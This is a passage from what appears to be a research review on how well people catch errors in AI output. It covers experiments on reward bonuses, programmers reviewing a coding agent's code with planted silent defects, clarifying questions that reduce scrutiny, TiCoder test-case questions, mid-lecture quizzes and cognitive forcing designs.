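The bonuses had a huge effect on how often people chose to "solve" a picture but very little effect on the results. Some people who were offered a bonus on every picture admitted that they chose to "solve" it and then entered the AI's answer. The targeted bonus worked slightly better, but people who received it reported a higher cognitive load and completed fewer pictures than the group without a bonus. Their load came partly from choosing to make an effort.

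In Johnson (2025), *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake took longer over their decisions with an AI but followed its wrong advice more often. Fifty-two people diagnosed a bone disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong on 12 of the 40 images. For some participants, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus was at risk. For the others, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50. The choice account predicts the extra time the second group took. They may have followed the wrong advice more often because they couldn't confirm their own diagnoses and so deferred to the AI under pressure. They also had to get 90 per cent right to keep the full bonus, a demanding target on images where the AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

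The closest experiment to safety review comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. They used sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. The bonus seemed to slow them down, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Without AI help, accuracy was 68.9 per cent with the bonus and 67.3 without it. With search results and evidence from the AI, it was 72.4 per cent with the bonus and 73.3 without. On sentences that the AI fact-checker had judged wrongly, unaided raters were more accurate with the bonus (67.1 per cent) than without it (61.4), though the difference was only just statistically significant. But when raters saw the AI's reasoning and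 verdict, the bonus did not reduce their overreliance on the AI.

This result counts against the idea that raters miss errors mainly because they don't make the effort to look. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because the average rater was well below the 80 per cent target and may have thought the bonus was out of reach. Jain and colleagues had also told everyone beforehand why the work mattered and asked them to put quality before speed.

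Other evidence fits the choice account better. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy made them less willing to rely on AI advice and more likely to answer correctly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of the AI's uncertainty, which should affect how likely people think an error is. With one display, people reported searching the internet to check 51 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of correct ones. With another kind of display, or none, they checked wrong answers no more often than correct ones.

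### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

In the experiments on mazes and images, a person could either take the AI's answer or do the task themselves. Reviewing a coding agent's work also requires deciding what to test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 programmers who each completed six short Python tasks with an agent in two rounds of three.

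In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task and faulty code for the other two. One fault made the automatic tests fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. The other was a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. Participants had to pass the tests before finishing a task, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed.

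One task was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39 per cent. In nearly every task they checked the code beyond running the compulsory tests, but the check was often too general. The table shows the tasks' progress from the first extra check to a successful repair.

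| | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made any extra check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Resolved it this way | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects outside this sequence, at least one by reading the code directly. In 23 tasks, the extra checking never became specific; participants reran an existing example, for instance, or asked the agent to "check" its own work. Some of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) similarly treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

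Participants were just as likely to make an extra check in both rounds, but they resolved 51 per cent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 per cent in the first. A simple choice account, in which people either check or don't, doesn't explain most of this improvement. Seeing their first results may have made participants expect hidden faults and choose better checks. One participant reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" and checking more thoroughly. Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

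Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they checked. They also spent 62 per cent of their time on the successful tasks not typing, compared with about 42 per cent on the others, which could mean they were reading or thinking.

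Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness suggest that they knew when they had checked less. On a five-point scale, the sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough for the one they resolved. Finding a defect may make people feel thorough, but the interviews also suggest that participants chose how much to check. One said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more."

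A measure of load would have helped show whether people chose not to check or were overloaded. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after every task, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't report the scores. The watch recordings of heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. We therefore can't tell whether people who missed a defect felt overwhelmed or found the task easy.

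### After a visible failure

If people check according to how likely they think an error is, an obvious failure should make them more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They seem to have forgotten the lesson after a single success, which would fit automation complacency.

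But the 11 tasks came from only six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants resolving between 8 and 75 per cent of the defects depending on the task. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this, but they call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure in its round, at 39 and 40 per cent. (The two groups above actually add up to 13 of 35, or 37 per cent.)

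A rate of 1 in 11 is also surprisingly low if the choice account is right. One success might return people to their usual level of care, but it shouldn't leave them far below the 39 per cent rate among people who hadn't yet seen a failure in that round. Chance probably explains part of the drop. Everyone had already seen the agent fail by the second round, so the comparison can't show how people behave before they first see it fail.

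### Skill and the cost of checking

The more skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The six who rated themselves beginners in Python resolved 16.7 per cent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

This fits load theory's claim that knowledge lets people handle more elements at once. But the theory also predicts that skill helps most with defects involving many elements, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't report skill separately for each defect. The defect participants missed most often was a single wrong comparison sign, which made the program merge two classes when one started just as the other ended. That doesn't seem likely to overload working memory, though nobody counted its elements in advance.

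The choice account explains the advantage of skill equally well. A programmer who can quickly think of the refund test can check with less effort, so she has more reason to do it. Skill may also help people interpret what they find. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, and more effort of the same kind might not have helped them.

### Confident about wrong code

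Participants were often confident in solutions that still contained a defect. They missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79 per cent) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for resolved ones, and showing participants their results after the first round barely reduced it.

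Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same mismatch in a simpler task. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers read short functions with AI-written assertions, about half of them wrong, and judged whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

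In signal detection terms, they had a hit rate of 0.49 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion of about +0.3. They leaned towards accepting assertions, but their low sensitivity was the bigger problem, because even without that bias they would have judged only about 62 per cent of each kind correctly.

As with the silent defects, programmers who caught a wrong assertion took longer on average than those who accepted one (123 seconds versus 97). But nobody assigned programmers to spend longer, so those who did may have already suspected something was wrong. When ten developers thought aloud in a follow-up, they often tried possible counterexamples after they had begun to doubt an assertion. If people look for counterexamples mainly when something already seems wrong, they will seldom test an assertion that looks right.

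The results offer little support for cognitive load theory. Wrong assertions were slightly more complex than correct ones on one measure of code complexity, but this didn't explain why people judged them less accurately. Programming experience and Python expertise didn't predict accuracy either, whereas the study of 36 programmers found differences by skill. That study was much smaller, but its tasks were also more open-ended, and participants had to think of their own tests. Experience may matter more on such tasks than in judging a single line of code.

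Kaufman and colleagues found that comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made people more confident than no comment, and less accurate than a complete comment. An explanation can therefore take time to read without helping people find the fault, and may persuade them that they have understood the code.

The choice account can explain why an overconfident reviewer stops checking. If she wrongly believes she has ruled out every fault, she sees no value in another minute of checking. She is still weighing the time and effort of checking against its benefits, but with the wrong chance of error, like the developer in the second row of the table. However, if researchers infer her beliefs from what she did, they can explain any decision to stop by saying she thought another check wasn't worthwhile. The account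 then becomes as hard to refute as load theory was when people classified the load after the result.

Researchers can avoid this by setting reviewers' beliefs about the error rate themselves. Lijo did this with an AI reviewer. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each business brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Repeating the experiment with human reviewers would show whether they also check less when they believe errors are rarer.

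### Capacity, choice or both

The choice account explains results in which people behave differently although the task is equally hard. The clearest case is the mazes, where a fifty-cent prize changed people's behavior. The account also explains why people monitor a consistently reliable system less than one whose reliability varies, since they decide how much to monitor based on what they expect from the system. The developers who spent much less time per line on large changes than on small ones may also have been choosing to, though overload could have played a part.

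Limited working memory capacity is the better explanation when people try hard and still miss faults that span several passages. The best direct evidence is the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, which linked working memory scores to finding these faults. Johnson's participants also tried harder without doing better, but they may have lacked knowledge of the disease rather than working memory capacity.

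Both accounts can explain why highlighted routes and programming skill help. Highlighting a route or knowing Python leaves a reviewer with less to hold in mind, and also makes checking take less effort. Experiments would have to vary both layout and rewards to separate the two effects.

Neither account explains much about the 23 tasks in which programmers made only general checks. The programmers were willing to do something extra, and there is no sign that the code overloaded them, but they lacked an idea of what might be wrong, such as a refund the program had failed to subtract.

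## Experiments on clarifying questions asked before the AI answers

A question from the AI might give a reviewer an idea of what to check, or it might make her think the AI has already dealt with the matter. Clarifying questions come before there is anything to review, so they can affect checking only by changing what the AI writes and what the reviewer expects of it.

### Why assistants ask

People often leave out things the AI needs to know. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which AI models assessed medical cases accurately when they received the full description. When laypeople acted out the same cases in conversation with the models, performance fell by more than half, largely because people had trouble giving the necessary details.

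An assistant that lacks a detail can guess it or ask for it. According to Zhang and Choi, in *Clarify When Necessary*, the choice should depend on how much the person values speed over care, and on whether one reading of the request is much likelier than the others. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the choice as a trade-off between the burden of answering and how well the result reflects the person's preferences. Preferences tend to be correlated, so a system can infer some from others, but these inferences have systematic biases that asking can reduce. A travel assistant might infer from a request for a cheap hotel that the traveller would also take a cheap late flight, which is wrong for someone who hates arriving at night. If answering questions also makes people read the result less carefully, that is another drawback to weigh against the better fit.

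### Satisfaction, effort and poor questions

Most research on clarifying questions has measured whether people like the questions and find what they want. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66 to 84 per cent found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12 and 17 per cent of participants' answers contradicted the description of the target product, so a clarifying question can also introduce an error that the person then has to catch.

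The effect of a clarifying question depends heavily on its quality. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang et al., 2024) warns that badly worded questions frustrate and confuse people. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi et al., 2023) found that good questions improved search performance and satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones did harm.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues also recorded how long people looked at the search results. The 89 participants did search tasks such as gathering information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. One good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and one poor question asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Average satisfaction was 3.65 out of 5 with only good questions, 3.33 with no questions and 3.00 with only poor ones.

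Without questions, people spent an average of 47 seconds on each page of results. With questions, they averaged 18 to 37 seconds, depending on the quality of the current question and the one before it. Only four of the nine differences were statistically significant. People who saw questions also made more searches and spent longer on the task as a whole, so the shorter time per page may not mean they paid less attention. They may have left a page early because a question had offered them a better search.

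People also tend to like it when chatbots ask them questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two versions of Google's Gemini, one trained to ask for context. People rated that version more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the version trained to ask for context and 3.3 with the ordinary one.

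A longer conversation doesn't necessarily involve more checking. People using the version that asked questions spent many of their turns answering them, while those using the ordinary version more often asked it to expand on something it had written. The questions may have shifted some of the initiative from the person to the AI. However, the two versions had different layouts, so the questions may not be the only cause of the difference. Sayres and colleagues did not test whether people caught mistakes.

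### Two questions before a recommendation

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of clarifying questions on 180 people recruited online. Each participant made three everyday decisions from a set of six, which included buying earbuds for cycling, planning a night in New York and finding a flat in Chicago. Half the participants received the AI's recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

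Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a matter of taste. For example, the earbuds had to let in outside sound, but the buyer could choose between a pair that would stay on and a pair that would fit in a pocket. The AI asked about taste in two of the three parts. Each participant got three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For people who answered questions, one of the broken requirements was in a part the AI had asked about, and the other was in the part it had not.

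A faulty paragraph followed the person's stated preference as well as a sound one did. For example, someone who wanted earbuds that stayed on might get a pair with hooks over the ears, but with sealed tips and noise cancelling that shut out the traffic. Each recommendation was about 200 words long and appeared next to the list of requirements, and participants knew that they should compare the two. They could accept the recommendation unchanged or select paragraphs to change and write what they would ask the AI about them.

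| | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, sound ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
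| Named the breach in a faulty one | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later reported having noticed the breach | 50% | 40% | No |

People who had answered questions spent about a third less time reviewing. The difference was similar when the recommendation was sound (53.3 seconds, against 75.5 for the other group), so finding more faults and stopping to think about them does not fully explain why the other group took longer.

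Clarifying questions are partly meant to increase acceptance of sound recommendations. Without questions, the experimenters' software chose between the two options at random, so people often received something they did not want. After questions, people asked to change 11 per cent of recommendations as a matter of taste, down from 19 per cent without them.

Some of the increase in acceptance of faulty recommendations probably has the same harmless cause. A person who dislikes the suggested restaurant will ask for a different one, and so reject a faulty plan without noticing the fault. Requests about taste fell from 18 per cent to about 11 per cent for these recommendations, which could account for up to half of the 13-point rise in acceptance. Naming the breach is a stricter test of whether someone found it. The eight-point difference on that measure may be real, but Zheng and colleagues would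 need a larger sample to establish it.

A signal detection analysis gives a similar result. If every request for a change counts as an objection, people who were asked no questions objected to 61 per cent of faulty recommendations and 39 per cent of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.56 and a criterion of 0. For people who were asked questions, the figures were 48 and 24 per cent, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.66 and a criterion of about +0.38. People could tell faulty recommendations from sound ones about as well with questions as without, but were less willing to object to either. Many objections were about taste, so the drop in objections doesn't mean that everyone had become less careful.

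### Faults in the matters the AI had asked about

The clearest evidence that questions reduced scrutiny comes from comparing the two kinds of breach among people who had answered questions.

| | No questions | Breach in a part the AI asked about | Breach in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 72% | 59% |
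| Named the breach | 38% | 23% | 37% |

All three differences between the last two columns are statistically significant. They can't be due to some breaches being harder to spot, because each of the 18 breaches appeared equally often in both positions. When the breach was in the part the AI had not asked about, people did almost exactly as well as those who had answered no questions.

Review time followed a different pattern, with people spending less time on the recommendation after being asked questions, wherever the breach was. They still found breaches in the part the questions didn't cover about as often as the group that wasn't asked any. Either some of the time they saved would not have gone to useful checking, or they gave that part more of their remaining attention. Timing the whole review can't distinguish these possibilities, but eye tracking could show how long people spent on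 each paragraph.

Some people also let a fault through after noticing it. At the end of the study, Zheng and colleagues explained each breach and asked participants whether they had spotted it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24 per cent of the recommendations where they reported noticing the specific problem, and in 90 per cent of those where they reported only suspecting that something was wrong. Hindsight may have affected these reports, since people gave them after hearing the answer. But if they are even roughly right, some of the failures came from a reluctance to act on a doubt.

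### Spare capacity that did not go into checking

Cognitive load theory has trouble explaining the missed breaches as overload because, as in the pilot, finding one took only a single comparison.

The questions also did not appear to add load. People rated the mental demand of evaluating a recommendation at 3.6 out of 7 after questions and 3.8 without them, which was not a significant difference. They also reported having slightly fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of after questions (4.9 against 5.3 out of 7). If people missed faults because they lacked mental capacity, this apparent small reduction in load should have helped them find more.

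The ratings count against one possible defense of the theory, which is that a stated preference is an extra element. On this view, a person checking the earbuds now has to confirm both that they will stay on and that they let in sound, and making the first comparison might keep the person from making the second. Evaluating a recommendation should then have felt more demanding when the breach was in a part the AI had asked about, but the ratings showed no such difference.

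Under the rule for classifying questions in advance, the earbuds question is not germane, because choosing a secure fit doesn't involve the need for outside sound or the noise cancelling. The theory would therefore correctly predict no benefit from the question. But it would not predict harm only to the parts the AI had asked about, since a distracting question should interfere with the whole review.

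The choice account fits better, since people who had answered questions felt less need to double-check the recommendations (5.1 against 5.7 out of 7). They may have thought an error was less likely, which would have made further checking seem less worthwhile, especially in the parts they had already discussed. However, Zheng and colleagues did not ask people how likely they thought an error was, so this is an inference. The single rating of mental demand is also weak evidence about load, since a low rating may only reflect less checking.

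### Feeling understood, a personal answer and familiarity

Zheng and colleagues offer three explanations. One draws on research into grounding, the process by which people in conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. When an AI asks who will install a lock and then uses the reply, the person may feel that the two of them have settled the installation, even though they have settled only who will do it and the lock may still arrive too late.

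People's ratings fit this explanation. Participants who had answered questions felt the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 versus 4.9 out of 7) and were more satisfied with it, but their general trust in it was not reliably higher. They seem to have thought this task was well specified without concluding that the AI was more dependable overall. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked them directly, most agreed that the questions had made them trust the final recommendation more.

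Another explanation is that the answer was tailored to the person. In the parts the AI had asked about, the paragraph always matched the person's choice, while in the other part the option was random. People may skim a paragraph that offers exactly what they asked for because it seems well considered, and read more closely when it suggests something they dislike. This explanation predicts the same difference between asked and unasked parts as grounding does, but it explains less well why people felt less need to double-check in general.

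Familiarity could account for some of the saved time, since people who have just thought about two ways of installing a lock can read a paragraph about installation more quickly. Familiarity alone wouldn't make them accept more faults, though it might lead them to look for the option they chose and stop once they found it.

The experiment can't separate the effect of feeling understood from the effect of receiving a personal answer, because the AI always used the replies. A follow-up could vary the two independently. In one group, the AI would ask questions but then pick the options at random. In another, it would ask nothing and use preferences from a form people had filled in a week earlier. If people in the first group still overlooked faults in the parts they had discussed, the conversation itself would be the cause.

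The explanations suggest different remedies. If people think a matter is settled, the assistant could state which requirements it has and has not checked. Zheng and colleagues warn that just marking a topic as "covered" might make things worse. They also suggest extra automatic checks on the parts the system has asked about, since people are likely to examine these least. These checks would work whichever explanation is right, provided they can detect the fault.

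### Low stakes and uncounted time

The experiment used imaginary purchases and trips, so participants did not have to live with a bad recommendation. Everyone who finished and passed the attention checks received the same £0.20 bonus. People spending their own money might check recommendations more after being asked questions, or they might be even more relieved to find an assistant that seems to understand them. The recommendations were also short, and each participant saw only three in one sitting. Someone who uses the same assistant for months could learn from its mistakes or stop checking altogether.

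The time measures do not include the time spent answering the questions. On average, people who answered questions spent about 26 seconds less reviewing the recommendation and 21 seconds less evaluating it. If answering two questions took them 47 seconds, both groups spent the same time on the task overall. Online participants often work at a steady pace to earn a reasonable hourly rate, so some may have given each decision a fixed amount of time and used part of it on the questions. This could explain the shorter reviews, but a general shortage of time would have made people miss more breaches in every part.

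The results also apply to only one kind of error, because every error in the main experiment broke a written requirement that the questions did not mention. Participants might have noticed at once if the AI had ignored a preference they had just expressed. An invented price or a false claim about a product could also produce different results.

### When the question is a test case

In an earlier experiment, clarifying questions made people better at judging the AI's work. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, a system that shows programmers test cases to find out what they want. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that accepts exactly two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". The programmer says no, because it has three runs, and TiCoder discards every candidate program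 that accepts that string.

The system chooses test cases that divide the candidates as evenly as possible. If five candidates pass a test and five fail, either reply removes half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the reply may remove only one.

Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task started with five programs, of which one was correct and four contained bugs that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had produced. The programmers had to decide which program, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked about two test cases and discarded programs that conflicted with the replies. One of these two proposed a result for each case and asked whether it was right, while the other asked the programmer to supply the result.

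| | No questions | Judge a proposed result | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Rated load (out of 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Both kinds of question significantly reduced rated cognitive load, but only asking programmers to judge proposed results significantly improved accuracy. The differences in time were not significant. Unlike in several experiments on code review, programmers who took longer were no more likely to be right. This may be because test cases gave some of them a quick way to reach the answer.

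Programmers who had to supply the result sometimes got it wrong. When the task was to find the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0, half of them answered 3 instead of 0. A wrong answer makes the system discard the correct program, so the programmer can't choose it. All the programmers who were shown 0 as the proposed result agreed with it. The paper acknowledges the risk that they might also have agreed with 3, although in another task programmers rejected both incorrect results the assistant proposed.

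### Why the two experiments came out differently

One reason is that TiCoder used the replies to remove faults before anyone reviewed the programs. After two correct replies, a programmer had three or four candidates left instead of five. A random guess would then be right only 25 to 33 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent, but the system may have removed the most tempting wrong programs. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the number of faults the same in both groups, so their questions could not help in this way.

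The questions also differed in content. To decide whether a function should accept "aa_bb_cc", a programmer has to apply the rule about two runs to a specific input, and that comparison exposes one of the bugs. This makes the question germane, unlike the one about earbuds. Cognitive load theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect in both cases, but this is only weak support because anyone who classifies the questions now already knows the results.

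The test cases also stayed available during the review, so programmers could run them on the remaining programs or change them to make new tests. A stated preference for self-installation gives a reviewer no similar way to check a delivery date.

The programmers using TiCoder had to choose among several programs and knew that most might be wrong, so they couldn't simply accept what they were given, whereas accepting the answer in the recommendation experiment took one click. A version of TiCoder that presented a single program after the questions would be a fairer comparison, because the programmer might then assume that a program matching both replies was correct.

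TiCoder's success isn't good evidence that clarifying questions make people check more. Two or three buggy programs remained after passing the test cases, and most people who judged proposed results avoided these programs, which suggests that the questions did not make people careless. But the paper does not compare how many checks people made with each assistant.

### Fewer faults against less scrutiny

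An organisation deciding whether its AI should ask clarifying questions needs to know how many faulty answers people will accept in total, which depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how often people accept them. In the recommendation experiment, people accepted 39 per cent of faulty answers when the AI asked no questions and 52 per cent when it did. At these rates, if an AI that asks no questions gives 200 faulty answers in every 1,000, people will accept 78 of them. If asking questions reduces the faulty answers to 150, people will still accept 78. Questions therefore reduce the number of accepted faults only if they prevent more than a quarter of the AI's mistakes.

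*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* tested TiCoder on 427 short Python problems, using a simulated programmer who always answered its questions correctly. After one question about a test case, the share of problems that GPT-4-32k solved with its top-ranked program rose from 67 to 82 per cent. Real programmers make mistakes in their replies, so they would gain less.

The benefit of clarifying questions depends on why the AI makes mistakes. A question can prevent an error that comes from misunderstanding the request, but asking about fit won't stop an assistant from choosing earbuds that block out traffic noise. People accepted 60 per cent of faulty answers in the parts the AI had asked about, so the questions would have to prevent about 35 per cent of the mistakes there to keep the number of accepted mistakes from rising. This is hardest when the AI already understands the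 request well and most of its remaining errors have other causes.

### Questions in the middle of a task

A coding agent may need to ask a question after it has begun work, when it finds two reasonable ways to continue. *Asking What Matters* finds that a good question in a software task must concern information that affects whether the task succeeds, and the user must be able to answer it. The research used simulated users, which make it easier to study many questions but can't show whether a person would later review the code less carefully.

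A mid-task question may affect a developer differently. If she is doing something else when it arrives, she has to recall what the agent was working on, which adds extraneous load. If she looks at the unfinished code before replying, she may learn something that helps her review it later. If she replies from memory and hears nothing more until the agent has changed another ten files, she may have forgotten what she agreed to.

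An agent fixing the blank-name bug might stop halfway to ask whether the form should reject an empty name or replace it with the guest label. If the results for everyday recommendations carry over, a developer who chooses rejection will be less likely to notice that the finished code still accepts three spaces. An experimenter could test this by having the agent ask some developers about names and others about an unrelated part of the same change, then planting the same fault in everyone's name check. Recording which inputs the developers tried would show whether those asked about names were less likely to test a blank name.

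## Experiments on questions that make people reason or keep them alert

People ask clarifying questions to find out what someone wants. A teacher who interrupts a lecture with a quiz already knows the answers, and asks so that the students will think about the material or at least stay alert. Checking questions are meant to do the same for a reviewer. Researchers first studied such questions in lectures and later in AI advice. Separate experiments have used questions to keep drivers alert on long, dull roads.

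### Quizzes in the middle of a lecture

In 2013, Karl Szpunar, Novall Khan and Daniel Schacter published two experiments on attention to a 21-minute recorded lecture about statistics. *Mind wandering and education* describes the second in detail. The lecture had four equal parts, and after each one everyone did unrelated arithmetic for about a minute. One group then took a two-minute test on what they had just heard. A second group read the same material instead, and a third carried on with the arithmetic. The researchers had told everyone that a test might follow each part. At random moments during the lecture, they asked people whether they were paying attention or thinking about something else.

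The tested group reported mind wandering at 19 per cent of these moments, compared with 39 per cent for the group that reread the material and 41 per cent for the group that did arithmetic. *Enhancing learning and retrieval of new information*, a review of research on tests given during study, reports that the tested group also took more notes and did better on the final part of the lecture. But each group had only 16 people, who answered one attention question in each part, so the percentages come from about 12 reports of mind wandering out of 64 in the tested group, and 25 and 26 in the others.

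Later experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. Welhaf, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts*, describe two by Jing and colleagues with 18 people per group. In one, tests made almost no difference to mind wandering (21 against 24 per cent), and in the other they reduced it from 15 per cent to 3. Welhaf and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 195 students, who were not allowed to take notes. Mind wandering was 40 per cent with tests and 47 per cent with rereading, a barely statistically significant difference. The tested students learned no more than the others. Mind wandering increased in both groups as the lecture went on, and the tests did not reliably slow the increase.

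The two minutes people spend answering questions fit both the older and the newer meaning of germane load. But the drop in mind wandering came afterwards, while everyone was watching the same video, and cognitive load theory has no obvious explanation for that. People who spent the two minutes rereading the same content did not get the same benefit.

Welhaf and colleagues discuss the possibility that people learn from a test how little they have mastered, so they try harder in the next part. Load theory leaves out such changes in effort. If the same happens in reviewing, a question about the first half of an AI's report could make someone read the second half more carefully, even if the two halves were unrelated. The larger experiment suggests the gain would be modest, since the tested students were still thinking about something else two-fifths of the time.

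### Explanations turned into questions

An AI that has spotted a flaw in an argument can explain the flaw or ask a question that leads the person to it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, compared these approaches in a study of 204 people, who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Suppose a statement reads, "Burglaries rose after the hostel opened, so its residents must be responsible." The AI could explain that the hostel's opening need not have caused the rise, or it could ask, "If burglaries rose after the hostel opened, does it follow that its residents committed them?"

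People recognised more of the flawed statements with questions than with explanations or with no help. The MIT Media Lab, where the team worked, says in its project description that questions also made people more inclined to verify the information in other sources. They may not have acted on that inclination, but it is the opposite of what happened after clarifying questions, when people felt less need to double-check.

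Load theory predicts this result, because answering the question requires a person to keep the premise and the conclusion in mind at the same time, and the flaw is in the connection between them. The choice account can also explain it, because a person can accept an explanation without thinking about it, while a question gives them no verdict to accept.

The AI in this experiment was always correct, which makes the result hard to apply to reviewing. Its questions were in effect hints based on the correct answer. When a coding agent writes a faulty name check, it usually hasn't detected the fault, and if it had, it could fix the code. If an AI wrongly classified a sound argument as flawed, its questions might also lead people to abandon a correct judgement. Testing that would require some misleading questions.

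### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a checklist or a required pause can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Cognitive forcing doesn't require the AI to detect errors in its advice.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested both. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained very little.

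One forcing design had people make both choices before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one added a warning when the AI was unsure.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
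|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the task difficult (out of 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance considerably, but people who used it still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Forcing also hardly changed accuracy over all the meals, so people who used it must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging by the figures, they found the right ingredient in about 67 per cent of those meals, compared with 72 per cent under the ordinary designs. In signal detection terms, forcing may have worked partly by making people more willing to object.

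Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But on average, only the complexity rating was reliably worse with forcing. Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but this could be due to chance. The trade-off was clearer between individuals, because people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. That could just mean that people who notice an AI's mistakes lose confidence in it.

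People found the task no more difficult with forcing than without it, so it seems unlikely that forcing worked by lowering the load. More likely, it got people to look at the plate. Only one of the three designs required people to commit to an answer, but the designs didn't differ reliably, so a half-minute wait may be enough to make someone form their own opinion.

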